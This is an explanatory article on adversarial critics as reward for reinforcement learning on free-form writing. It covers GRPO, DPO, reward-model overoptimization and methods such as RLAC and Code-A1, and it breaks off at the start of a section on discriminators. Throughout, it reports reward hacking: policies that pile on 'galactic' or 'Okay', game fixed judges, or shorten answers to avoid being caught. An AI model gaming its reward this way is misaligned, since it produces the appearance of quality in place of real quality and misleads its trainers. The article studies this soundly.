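# Adversarial critics as a source of reward for free-form text generation

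## Why free-form writing has no ready reward, and what a learning critic is

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers. A reward function gives each answer a numerical score, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable. In mathematics and programming, a short program can compute the score by comparing a result with an answer key or running tests. No such program exists for essays, biographies, poems or research reports. Since late 2025, several research groups have tried to get a reward for such writing from a second language model, a critic, which they train alongside the model that writes. The critic searches the current answers for faults, its findings become the reward, and it keeps learning as the writing changes.

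### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. Suppose the prompt asks for an eight-sentence biography of Michael Jackson. The policy picks each token (a word or a piece of one) partly at random, so it can produce four different biographies from the same prompt. The reward function scores all four. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make the better-scoring biographies more likely and the worse-scoring ones less likely, and the process repeats with new prompts and samples. The algorithm receives only the scores, not a corrected biography, so a quality that the scores don't reflect has no direct effect on training.

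Much of the research on critics uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. For each prompt the policy samples a group of G answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each answer receives an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If the four biographies earn 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, the mean is 0.7. The update reinforces the first, leaves the second alone and suppresses the other two. Every token in a biography gets the same advantage, including the tokens of a true sentence in a mostly false text. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. GRPO clips the ratio between new and old token probabilities, which limits how far one batch can push the policy. Some versions don't divide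 by the standard deviation.

Most training set-ups also charge the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning began. With $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the answer, the objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average, over answers that the policy writes, of $\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy favors answers that the reference model would rarely write. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty is meant to keep the policy among answers on which the reward is accurate and to stop it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring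 answers.

### A sum, a biography and a poem

None of this machinery determines where the reward comes from. For some tasks, a reward is easy to compute. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses a puzzle called Countdown, in which the policy must combine four whole numbers to make 24. Given 4, 7, 8 and 8, one solution is (7 − 8/8) × 4. Finding a solution takes some search, but a few lines of code can check it. A verifier is a procedure like this one that decides whether a whole answer is correct.

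A biography has no single result to check. It has a long list of facts, and each one is a separate criterion. In *RLAC* (2025), a paper on training with an adversarial critic, the eight-sentence biographies of an untrained Qwen3-8B (an open model with 8 billion parameters) held on average 22.5 correct facts and 12 incorrect ones. The paper treats an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion, which makes the goal a product:

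$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{c \in C(x)} R(x,y,c)\Big]$$

Here $C(x)$ is the set of criteria for the prompt, and $R$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $c$ and 0 if it fails. This standard is strict, since a policy that got each of 34 facts right 99 percent of the time, independently, would write a fully correct biography only about 71 percent of the time. The share of correct facts is a more lenient measure, but a policy can raise it by leaving out anything doubtful, so someone still has to decide how much to penalize omissions. Either way, a trainer has to extract and look up every fact in every sample, which takes more work as the text gets longer. For a computer program, the set of criteria is endless because every possible input is another test.

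Readers do not agree on which criteria a poem should meet. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, point out that many different responses can satisfy the same open-ended prompt, and that a response can be creative but unfaithful to the request, or well grounded but badly organized. Even experts can still disagree after the criteria are written down. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when they rated model responses against a shared, calibrated set of criteria.

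### Reward models built from preferences

People who cannot say what makes a story good can often say which of two stories they prefer. The established way to use this is a reward model, a network that learns from many such choices to give any answer a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If $y^+$ is the answer people preferred and $y^-$ the one they rejected, then

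$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, people should be equally likely to choose either one, and if one answer leads by 2 points, they should choose it about 88 percent of the time. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over the dataset. Only differences between scores matter, so a single score means nothing on its own. Trainers typically start from an existing language model, add a layer that outputs one number, fit the model, and then use it as a fixed reward model while the policy trains.

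Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, goes from the pairs to the policy without a separate reward model. The derivation starts from the KL-penalized objective above, whose best possible policy has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The normalizing term $Z(x)$ sums over every possible answer and is too expensive to compute. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

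$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)$$

Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the update is largest for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. The pairs do not have to come from people. In work on critics, the preferred answer is often one that passed the critic's checks.

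### What goes wrong when training pushes hard

A reward model is an estimate fitted to the kinds of answers in its training data. Reinforcement learning then searches for the answers the estimate rates highest, and the search leads away from that data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the resulting damage. Because human ratings were too expensive, the paper used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human raters. The gold model's choices supplied the training data for smaller "proxy" reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The paper then trained policies against the proxies and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

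The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning fitted

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants of the fit (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the price of the KL penalty). By this formula the peak falls at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and everything after it is harm. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and so a later and higher peak. A larger policy started from a better place but peaked at nearly the same distance.

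According to Gao and colleagues, random error in the proxy makes the policy's real gains smaller than its apparent ones, but under simple assumptions about the error it cannot turn gains into losses. They attribute the downturn mainly to answers outside the proxy's training distribution. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy would learn to reward length, with no data to show when an answer becomes too long. In their experiments, the KL penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve but did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though they warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

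Overoptimization still occurs in DPO, even though DPO drops the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the same formula fits the rise and fall of DPO's win rates.

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 era. In October 2026 Baldo and colleagues found the same pattern with a far more capable policy, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which they trained to write short stories against a reward model fitted to human preferences between stories. The reward model's score kept rising, but the policy's score on an outside creative-writing benchmark, which they treat as an estimate of true quality, peaked at 58.9 and had dropped to 54.8 by step 200. By then almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In a parallel experiment on counseling, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" went from almost none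 to about 60 percent. One such reply, or one story about a galactic empire, is fine on its own, so a reward model that scores each answer separately cannot detect the repetition. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a different flaw, in which a reward model had come to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

Replacing the preference model with written criteria and a judge model (a language model prompted to grade answers) does not remove the problem either. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions using a judge model that checked each answer against a fixed list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge graded answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same answers climbed to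 72 percent. If either judge were consistently too strict or too lenient, its scores would all be shifted up or down, but their trend would not change. Yang, Guo and colleagues concede that the comparison alone cannot rule out that the stronger judge's errors changed as the policy changed.

More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the proxy-and-gold design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They optimized by picking or reweighting samples, without training a policy. The best achievable improvement grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theory, the KL divergence up to which optimization is worthwhile grows with the logarithm itself, so ten times as much data raises it by about 2.3 units, whether the starting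 point is a thousand comparisons or a million. Their proof assumes that the pairs are chosen in advance, without knowledge of the rewards, so it does not cover comparisons collected from a policy as it changes.

### A critic that goes on learning

If a reward model fails because the policy has left its training data behind, the obvious remedy is to collect new data where the policy now is. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for this. Split a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages, retrain the reward model before each stage, assume that the constants stay the same and that distances add up, and the final gold score is

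$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

The extra term moves the peak $k$ times as far out. *DeepSeekMath* already applied a version of the idea to mathematics by continuing to train the reward model on the policy's latest samples, with 10 percent of older data mixed in.

Correcting a reward model once seems to achieve little. Baldo and colleagues listed the tricks that their counseling policy had learned, built about 15,000 new preference pairs that marked those tricks as bad, and added them to the roughly 30,000 samples used to train the original reward model. A policy trained against the new model improved and then declined, as before, but its tricks were mostly different. The two reward models had almost identical accuracy on held-out preferences, 78.5 and 78.6 percent, so this standard test did not reveal the problem.

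A learning critic makes the correction continuous by training alongside the policy, on answers the policy has just written. In the adversarial form, the critic earns reward when it catches the policy out, and the policy earns reward when it is not caught. When a habit such as the "galactic" stories starts to spread, the critic can earn reward by detecting it, and the habit then stops earning the policy reward. Researchers often compare this with a static critic, the same kind of model with its weights frozen while the policy trains. Kim and colleagues argue that a static critic becomes misaligned because the policy's typical failures and its ability to act on criticism both change.

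### The other meaning of "critic"

The word "critic" already has a different meaning in reinforcement learning. In actor-critic methods, the actor is the policy and the critic is a value estimator, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished answer. Suppose it predicts 0.6 after the fourth sentence of a biography and 0.4 after the fifth. The drop suggests that the fifth sentence did harm, and the algorithm can assign blame to that sentence, whereas GRPO would spread it evenly over the whole text. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, works this way. GRPO drops the estimator, which is typically as large as the policy, and uses the group average instead. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) is referring to this estimator when it notes that GRPO "foregoes the critic model".

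The two also fail differently. A value estimate serves as a baseline that the algorithm subtracts from rewards that come from elsewhere. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note in *Bringing Value Models Back* that such a baseline leaves the training objective unchanged on average, so a poor estimator mostly makes learning noisier. A critic, in the sense used from here on, produces the reward itself, so if it is wrong, the policy trains toward the wrong thing. The two are easy to confuse because value estimators can now look like critics. Shan and colleagues' estimator is a language model that reasons in writing about a partial solution before scoring it from 0 to 10, but the score only predicts a reward that is determined elsewhere.

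### What the critic needs from outside

A critic that learns can adapt as the policy changes, but it won't necessarily be right. If a critic earned a point for each fault it reported, with nobody checking, its best strategy would be to report a fault in every biography. All the biographies would then get the same reward, the GRPO advantages would be zero, and training would stop. Rewarding the two models for agreement would be no better, since they could agree that everything is excellent. Something other than the two models has to determine whether the critic was right. When an experiment in *RLAC* replaced the outside check on the critic's claims with random labels, the trained policy's share of correct facts was 0.607, slightly below the 0.619 of the model before any training.

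The methods in use draw on three outside sources, and the choice among them depends largely on the task.

A **validator** is a tool that tests one named criterion. In *RLAC*, the critic picks one claim as likely to be false, and the validator checks it against Wikipedia. For code, the critic proposes a test case and the validator runs it. The validator doesn't have to judge the whole answer, so it can work where no verifier exists. But the criterion must be one that a tool can check, such as whether a birth date is correct, so a validator can't help decide whether a stanza is moving.

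**Demonstrations** are answers by experts or stronger models. Cai and colleagues show the critic two answers to the same question, one from an expert and one from the policy, and reward it for identifying the expert's. The outside information here is the record of who wrote each answer, which is certain, easy to obtain, and available for poems as well as mathematics. But this record does not establish that the expert's answer is better, and a critic can earn its reward by using any feature that reveals which answer is the expert's.

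A judge model can assess nearly anything that someone can describe in a prompt. In Kim and colleagues' method, the critic writes feedback on a draft and the policy uses it to revise the draft. A judge model then reads the instruction, draft, feedback and revision and gives a score from 1 to 10, which becomes the critic's reward. The method can be used for tasks that have neither checkable facts nor expert examples. But it also reintroduces a fixed grader indirectly, through the critic's reward, and Yang and colleagues have measured how a policy can keep raising a fixed judge's score after its answers have stopped improving.

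## Critics that name one fault for an outside tool to check

One wrong fact is enough to show that a biography is not fully correct. *RLAC* (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic), which appeared in November 2025 and at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, therefore avoids checking whole answers. The critic names one fact, and the validator looks up only that fact. If the fact is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0, and the rewards are swapped if it is right.

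### From all criteria to the worst one

Under the strict standard, an answer's score is the product of its verdicts $R(x,y,c)$. Since each verdict is either 0 or 1, the smallest one always has the same value as the product:

$$\prod_{c \in C(x)} R(x,y,c) = \min_{c \in C(x)} R(x,y,c)$$

For a biography with 26 right facts and 4 wrong ones, both sides are 0. This rewriting saves no work by itself, because someone still has to go through the list to find the smallest value. *RLAC* hands the search to the critic. With $q(c|x,y)$ for the probability that the critic names criterion $c$ after reading prompt $x$ and answer $y$, the objective becomes

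$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{c \sim q(\cdot|x,y)}\,\big[R(x,y,c)\big]$$

The policy $\pi$ tries to make the average verdict high and the critic tries to make it low.

This game has the same solution as the original objective, but only if the critic names a real fault in every answer that has one, including the odd answers of a half-trained policy. The average of $R$ over any mixture of criteria is never lower than the smallest $R$, and it equals the smallest $R$ only when the critic puts all its probability on criteria that the answer fails. The critic can in principle do this for each answer separately, because it chooses after reading the answer.

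Actual critics miss some faults. Let $h$ be the probability that the critic names a real fault in a given answer. If the validator makes no mistakes, the policy's expected reward for that answer is $1-h$. A faultless answer has $h = 0$ and earns 1, as it should. A faulty answer should earn 0 but earns $1-h$, so a weak critic always errs in the policy's favor. The policy can then raise its reward by making fewer mistakes or by making mistakes that the critic tends to miss. Training the critic alongside the policy is meant to prevent the second.

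### One round of training

Training starts from two copies of the same language model, one as policy and one as critic. For biographies, a round goes like this:

1. For each prompt, the policy writes K = 10 biographies.
2. For each biography, the critic proposes N = 4 faults. Each proposal has three lines: a reason, the number of the sentence, and the wrong claim in at most eight words.
3. The validator gives a verdict on each proposal.
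4. Biographies that survive become preferred answers, biographies with a confirmed fault become rejected ones, and a DPO update shifts the policy toward the preferred kind.
5. Proposals that exposed a real fault become preferred outputs for the critic, the other proposals become rejected ones, and a second DPO update trains the critic.

The critic is trained with the same DPO loss as the policy, but its input is the prompt and the biography, and its outputs are proposals instead of answers. The validator rejects a proposal if the fact was right or the proposal was invalid, so the critic is not rewarded for finding fault with everything. After each round the updated models become the new reference models, so the constant $\beta$ in the loss restrains how far the models move within a round, but not how far they move from their starting point over the whole run.

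The paper describes step 4 in two ways. The pseudocode uses a single proposal to judge each biography, while an appendix describes the preferred biographies as those that pass all of the critic's checks. The number of lookups suggests that the same set of four proposals per biography is used for both updates. With 120 training prompts, 10 biographies per prompt and 4 proposals per biography, a round takes 4,800 lookups, and every total in the paper's main biography results is a multiple of 4,800.

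K and N have opposing effects. DPO needs at least one preferred and one rejected biography for the same prompt, and a larger K makes getting both more likely. A larger N uncovers more faults, but it requires more lookups and leaves fewer surviving biographies. The method doesn't depend on DPO, and *RLAC* notes that GRPO or PPO could replace it.

### What the two validators do

For biographies, the validator first runs an entailment check, which tests whether the sentence the critic pointed to makes the claim. Without this check, a critic could win by attributing an invented falsehood to the biography. If the claim passes, the validator then checks it against Wikipedia using part of FactScore, a tool that splits a text into single facts, checks each one, and reports the share that are right.

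The critic has no access to Wikipedia, and its prompt instructs it to rely on existing knowledge, so it can presumably learn from the verdicts only which kinds of claim tend to be wrong. The paper shows which sentence the critic picked from an eight-sentence biography of the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud before and after training. The untrained critic picked the first sentence and denied that Wadud is a prominent Islamic scholar based in the United States, the best-documented claim in the text. The trained critic picked the sixth sentence, which describes Wadud as the first woman to lead a Friday prayer in a major American mosque, and gave as its reason that the prayer took place in a church hall in New York. This accusation is much more useful because the sentence is plausible and only one detail of it is wrong.

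A poor critic can make the policy slightly worse before the critic improves. In the run with Qwen3-8B and eight-sentence biographies, the share of correct facts fell from 0.653 to 0.641 at the start. The paper attributes the drop to the critic's early proposals, which were often trivial or mistaken and gave the policy little useful signal.

For code, the critic writes a test input but not the expected output. The validator runs a reference solution and the policy's program on that input and compares their outputs, taking the reference solution's output as correct. If the reference solution cannot handle the input, the test is invalid. The training problems came without reference solutions, so the researchers generated them with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and kept those that passed the dataset's own tests.

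One of the paper's examples is a function that resizes a drawing canvas. The policy's program returned a blank canvas of the new size, losing the existing drawing. The untrained critic proposed resizing an empty canvas, a test that the faulty program passes. The trained critic proposed enlarging a canvas with four filled pixels, which exposes the bug. However, the problem statement doesn't explicitly require the program to keep the old drawing, so the verdict depends on whether the reference solution keeps it.

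### How a sharper critic changes the reward

Suppose a biography has 30 facts, of which 4 are wrong. Checking them all takes 30 lookups. A critic that names one fact at random takes one lookup and finds a fault with probability 4/30, or 13 percent, so the policy's expected reward is 0.87, the share of facts that are correct. A random critic therefore gives the same average reward as exhaustive checking with partial credit, but with much more noise.

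The table compares the expected reward for three biographies of 30 facts each as the critic improves. It assumes that the critic is some number of times as likely to name any given wrong fact as any given right one, with a higher number meaning a better critic.

| How much likelier the critic is to name a wrong fact | 4 wrong facts | 1 wrong fact | No wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely (random) | 0.87 | 0.97 | 1 |
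| 5 times | 0.57 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 25 times | 0.21 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 100 times | 0.06 | 0.22 | 1 |
| Always names a wrong fact | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a random critic, the faultless biography earns on average only 0.13 more than the one with four errors, and a single lookup will usually fail to tell them apart. As the critic improves, this gap grows to 1. But the gap between four errors and one error first grows from 0.10 to 0.33 and then shrinks to zero, so a perfect critic gives the policy no extra reward for removing three of four errors.

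This matters at the start of training. Before training, Qwen3-8B got about 65 percent of the facts right in biographies of about 34 facts each. If errors were independent, it would write a fully correct biography less than once in a million tries. With a perfect critic, all ten samples would fail, so DPO would have no preferred answers to learn from. Under the max-min objective the critic should be perfect, but in practice the policy can start learning only because the critic misses some errors.

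The critics in the experiments remained far from perfect. Late in training, about 60 percent of the facts that the adversarial critic flagged as wrong in biographies were correct. Judging by the accuracy of the finished policies, a random choice would have landed on a correct fact 80 to 90 percent of the time.

### Results on biographies and medical questions

*RLAC* mainly compares its method with FactTune-FS (Tian et al., 2024), which also trains with DPO but uses FactScore to check every fact in every sample. Both methods used 120 people from a Wikipedia dataset for training and 50 others for testing, and sampled 10 biographies per prompt. The prompt set the length at four or eight sentences. Four-sentence biographies contain about 17 facts on average, and eight-sentence ones contain about 30.

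| Model and length | Method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FactScore | Lookups in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 4 sentences | Untrained | 10.07 | 6.43 | 0.610 | – |
| | FactTune-FS | 10.66 | 3.48 | 0.754 | 214,911 |
| | Adversarial critic | 10.54 | 3.04 | 0.776 | 57,600 |
| Qwen3-4B, 8 sentences | Untrained | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 | – |
| | FactTune-FS | 20.65 | 5.99 | 0.775 | 341,657 |
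| | Adversarial critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 | 48,000 |
| Qwen3-8B, 4 sentences | Untrained | 12.65 | 5.53 | 0.696 | – |
| | FactTune-FS | 13.31 | 3.63 | 0.786 | 168,735 |
| | Adversarial critic | 13.14 | 3.37 | 0.796 | 38,400 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8 sentences | Untrained | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | – |
| | FactTune-FS | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| | Adversarial critic | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

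The adversarial critic performed better in all four settings and needed 3.7 to 7.1 times fewer lookups. This difference in lookups tends to grow with text length, because exhaustive checking needs more lookups for every added fact, while the critic makes four proposals regardless of length.

The adversarial critic's lead in accuracy is less certain than its reduction in lookups. When the experiment was repeated with Qwen3-4B and eight sentences under three random seeds, the adversarial critic had an average FactScore of 0.831 and FactTune-FS had 0.793, with standard deviations of 0.016 and 0.017. The difference is a little over two standard deviations. The lead on Qwen3-8B, 0.889 against 0.867, comes from single runs and is not much larger than the variation between seeds. On Qwen3-8B, FactTune-FS also produced slightly more correct facts per biography, and the adversarial critic scored higher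 because it left fewer errors. The reduction in lookups was consistent across the Qwen3-4B seeds, with an average of about 71,000 for the adversarial critic and 403,000 for FactTune-FS.

The researchers also built a set of 170 common medical conditions, again with 120 for training. Qwen3-4B was already accurate on these, with a FactScore of 0.909. FactTune-FS raised it to 0.945 with 524,329 lookups, and the adversarial critic raised it to 0.955 with 76,800. The 0.01 gap means little without repeated runs, but matching exhaustive checking with about a seventh of the lookups is still useful. In biography runs with LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, the critic also gave higher accuracy with fewer lookups.

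FactScore supplied the training verdicts for both methods and also graded the final texts, so the results would not show whether either policy had learned to exploit a weakness in FactScore. One known weakness is double counting. *RLAC* gives the example of a sentence calling Aaron Kwok "a renowned Hong Kong singer and actor", which FactScore can split into overlapping facts, such as that Kwok is a singer, a Hong Kong singer, and a renowned Hong Kong singer. Exhaustive checking counts every version toward the reward, so one easy statement can outweigh several harder ones. A critic that names single faults avoids some of this distortion in training, but the distortion remains in the final scores.

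The lookup totals also leave out the computation needed to run and train a second model as large as the policy, which the adversarial method requires. There are ways to check less without a critic. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) had a 32-billion-parameter model compare the entire answer with retrieved documents in a single pass, and gave a reward of 1 if the model found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. This ran two to four times as fast as extracting and checking claims one by one. The comparisons in *RLAC* do not include a check of this kind, so the advantage of a critic over a single pass is unknown.

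### The pull toward saying less

An all-or-nothing standard favors short answers. If each fact has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a biography with 30 facts is fully correct with probability $0.95^{30}$, or 21 percent. With 15 facts, the probability is 46 percent. Adding a fact that is right with probability $p$ multiplies the chance of a fully correct biography by $p$, so no addition can raise that chance, and a policy optimized for this objective alone would write almost nothing.

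The pressure to write less grows as the critic improves. With a random critic, both biographies have an expected reward of 0.95, because the critic samples one fact regardless of length. With a perfect critic, the longer biography's expected reward falls to 0.21 and the shorter one's to 0.46. The critic cannot counteract this pressure by pointing out omissions, because the entailment check rejects any claim that is not in the text.

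Chen and colleagues pursued the same strict goal without a critic. Before training, Qwen3-8B made an average of 30.0 claims per biography on their test set, of which 8.8 were correct. After training, it made 13.6 claims, of which 8.6 were correct. The policy mostly dropped incorrect claims, which most readers would prefer. But the outcome depended on the KL penalty. With a coefficient of 0.001, the policy could get reward for very short, uninformative answers, and raising the coefficient to 0.003 prevented this. Chen and colleagues also stopped training whenever the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10 percent.

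The number of correct claims does not show whether an answer still includes the important ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, measured this with a checklist of points that a good answer to each question should cover. They trained Qwen3-4B with a reward of 1 if a judge model found support for every factual sentence. The share of fully supported answers rose from 0.214 to 0.412, but coverage of the checklist fell from 0.459 to 0.334 and the number of claims fell from 16.0 to 11.7. A second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, lost more than half of its coverage. In early runs with that model, answers shrank sharply within a few training steps, and they had to add a penalty for answers too short to judge.

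Rewarding coverage directly counters the pull toward covering less, but it sacrifices accuracy. When Wang and colleagues gave half the weight to full support, 40 percent to the checklist and 10 percent to a comparison with the untrained model's answer, Qwen3-4B covered more than it had before training (0.499). However, the share of fully supported answers reached only 0.273, so most of the gain in accuracy was lost. The method also needs a checklist, which other language models wrote in this case.

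Rewarding a policy for the proportion of its claims that are correct can make its answers less helpful. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a policy trained this way learned to write vague statements that were trivially true, or correct facts that had little to do with the question. Its score on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers for helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. With the all-or-nothing reward, the score was almost unchanged at 53.9.

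The effect was mild in the biography experiments of *RLAC*. Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies went from about 34 facts to about 27, but correct facts rose from 22.5 to 24.3. The fixed number of sentences probably helped, since the policy could not stop early. It could still write less specific sentences, and the drop in total facts suggests it did to some extent. In a separate test with a frozen critic, the policy also lost correct facts.

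### Results on code

Code does not have the same problem with omissions, because a program that leaves out a required feature fails the tests for it. Nobody can run every possible test, so the usual approach is to run a fixed set. *RLAC* compares its critic with one such method, AceCoder-Rule, which rewards programs according to the tests that come with each training problem.

Average scores across nine benchmark results were as follows:

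| Starting model | Untrained | AceCoder-Rule | Adversarial critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 50.8 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.1 | 55.9 | 56.6 |

The adversarial method's leads are under one point, and AceCoder-Rule did better on a few individual benchmarks. The adversarial method ran 192,000 tests in training, about 97.5 percent fewer than AceCoder-Rule's roughly 7.86 million. Much of this reduction comes from using less training data, 2,000 problems against about 22,000. Per problem, it ran about 96 tests against 357, less than a fourfold reduction. Tests also take little compute to run, and the paper reports the count only for completeness. The more interesting result is that training with a critic's tests on a small set of problems improved the policy at least as much as training with fixed tests on a set eleven times as large.

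A Qwen model wrote the reference solutions, so a policy from the same family might have benefited from the similarity. To test this, the researchers repeated the Instruct experiment with reference solutions by GPT-4o. The average was 56.5, compared with 56.6 with the Qwen solutions, so the shared model family does not explain the gain.

*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) developed a similar method and examined more closely what makes a test useful. Its critic reads a program and writes five tests for it, each with an input and a predicted output. A known correct solution then runs on the same inputs. The critic's reward gives equal weight to the share of valid tests and to how many of them the program fails. Both parts were necessary. Rewarding only failed tests made training erratic, and the critic's score for writing correct tests that catch planted bugs fell from 7.14 to 3.94.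 When only validity counted, the critic settled on trivial tests that any program would pass.

The policy's reward is the share of tests its program passes, so a partly correct program gets partial credit. Training with the adaptive critic raised a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's average score across three benchmarks from 51.21 to 56.95, compared with 56.23 for training on fixed tests written by people. At 3 billion parameters, the average was 66.15 with the critic and 65.14 with fixed tests, and at 7 billion it was 70.72 and 70.37. Most of the improvement thus comes from running tests at all, and the adaptive critic adds at most about one point.

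The critic's advantage seems to come from reading the program. When the researchers hid the program and showed the critic only the problem statement, the smallest policy's average dropped to 55.00, below the result for the fixed tests. In one example, a program for finding three numbers that sum to zero passed the human-written tests but mishandled repeated values, and the critic learned to target this flaw with inputs such as [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1]. The critic's continued adaptation may matter less, since the smallest policy still reached 56.75 when the researchers used a fixed set of tests from an already trained critic.

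*Code-A1* also gives a reason for keeping the two roles in separate models. A single model that writes both the programs and the tests loses reward when its tests are weak, but it can make up for that loss when its own programs pass them. With separate models, the critic receives no reward when the policy's programs pass, so it gains nothing by writing weak tests.

### What happens without a reliable validator

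All of these results depend on the validator. When random labels replaced its verdicts in *RLAC*, the trained policy ended up slightly less accurate than the untrained model. Qwen3-4B's biographies had 19.84 correct facts, up from 19.62 before training, and 12.83 incorrect ones, up from 12.08. These changes are small and look more like a failure to learn anything than the destabilized training the paper describes.

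If the validator gives the wrong verdict with the same probability $\varepsilon$ in every case, the expected reward becomes $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)R$, where $R$ is the expected reward with an error-free validator. The difference in expected reward between passing and failing is therefore multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. An error rate of 10 percent leaves four fifths of that difference, and random verdicts ($\varepsilon = 0.5$) leave none. This is consistent with the code experiments, in which the policy improved even though the dataset's tests and the reference solutions were imperfect.

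Consistent validator errors are more dangerous than random ones. If the validator marked true facts as wrong whenever Wikipedia didn't mention them, the critic would earn reward by naming those facts, and the policy would learn to leave them out. Training the critic for longer would make this worse, because the critic would get better at finding these errors. Random labels cannot test for this problem because they contain no pattern for the critic to exploit.

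The method therefore covers only tasks whose parts can be checked, although *RLAC* predicts in its conclusion that the method will extend to stories and scientific writing. In a story, a tool could check whether a character's age changes between chapters, but not whether the ending is dull.

A language model could check complaints of the second kind, and Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of how well this works in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*. They adapted the method as a baseline for four tasks about understanding people, with a frozen language model in place of an outside validator. Compared with the untrained Qwen3.5-9B, scores rose by 1.50 points on judging intentions, 2.29 on judging sentiment and 10.55 on following a user's stated preferences, and fell by 1.15 on recognizing humor. They also tried a simpler reward, in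 which the frozen model only labeled answers correct or incorrect. The two approaches scored within about 1.5 points of each other on intentions, sentiment and humor. The critic did clearly better only on preferences, by 8.5 points. In that task the evidence is often written out in the earlier conversation, so a language model can check a specific complaint by reading the text.

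## Critics that tell the model's answers from an expert's

No tool can check whether a poem is good, but there are many good poems to learn from. A discriminator is a critic that learns to tell an expert's answers from the policy's, and rewards the policy for answers that resemble the expert's. The idea goes back to work on images in 2014 and on simulated robots in 2016. Early attempts to apply it to text gave poor results, but in late 2025 two research groups revived it with pretrained language models.

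### The original game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other to produce images. The generator turns random noise into an image. The discriminator looks at an image $y$ and outputs $D(y)$, the probability that it came from the training data and not from the generator. With $p$ for the distribution of the real data and $q$ for that of the generator's outputs, the game is

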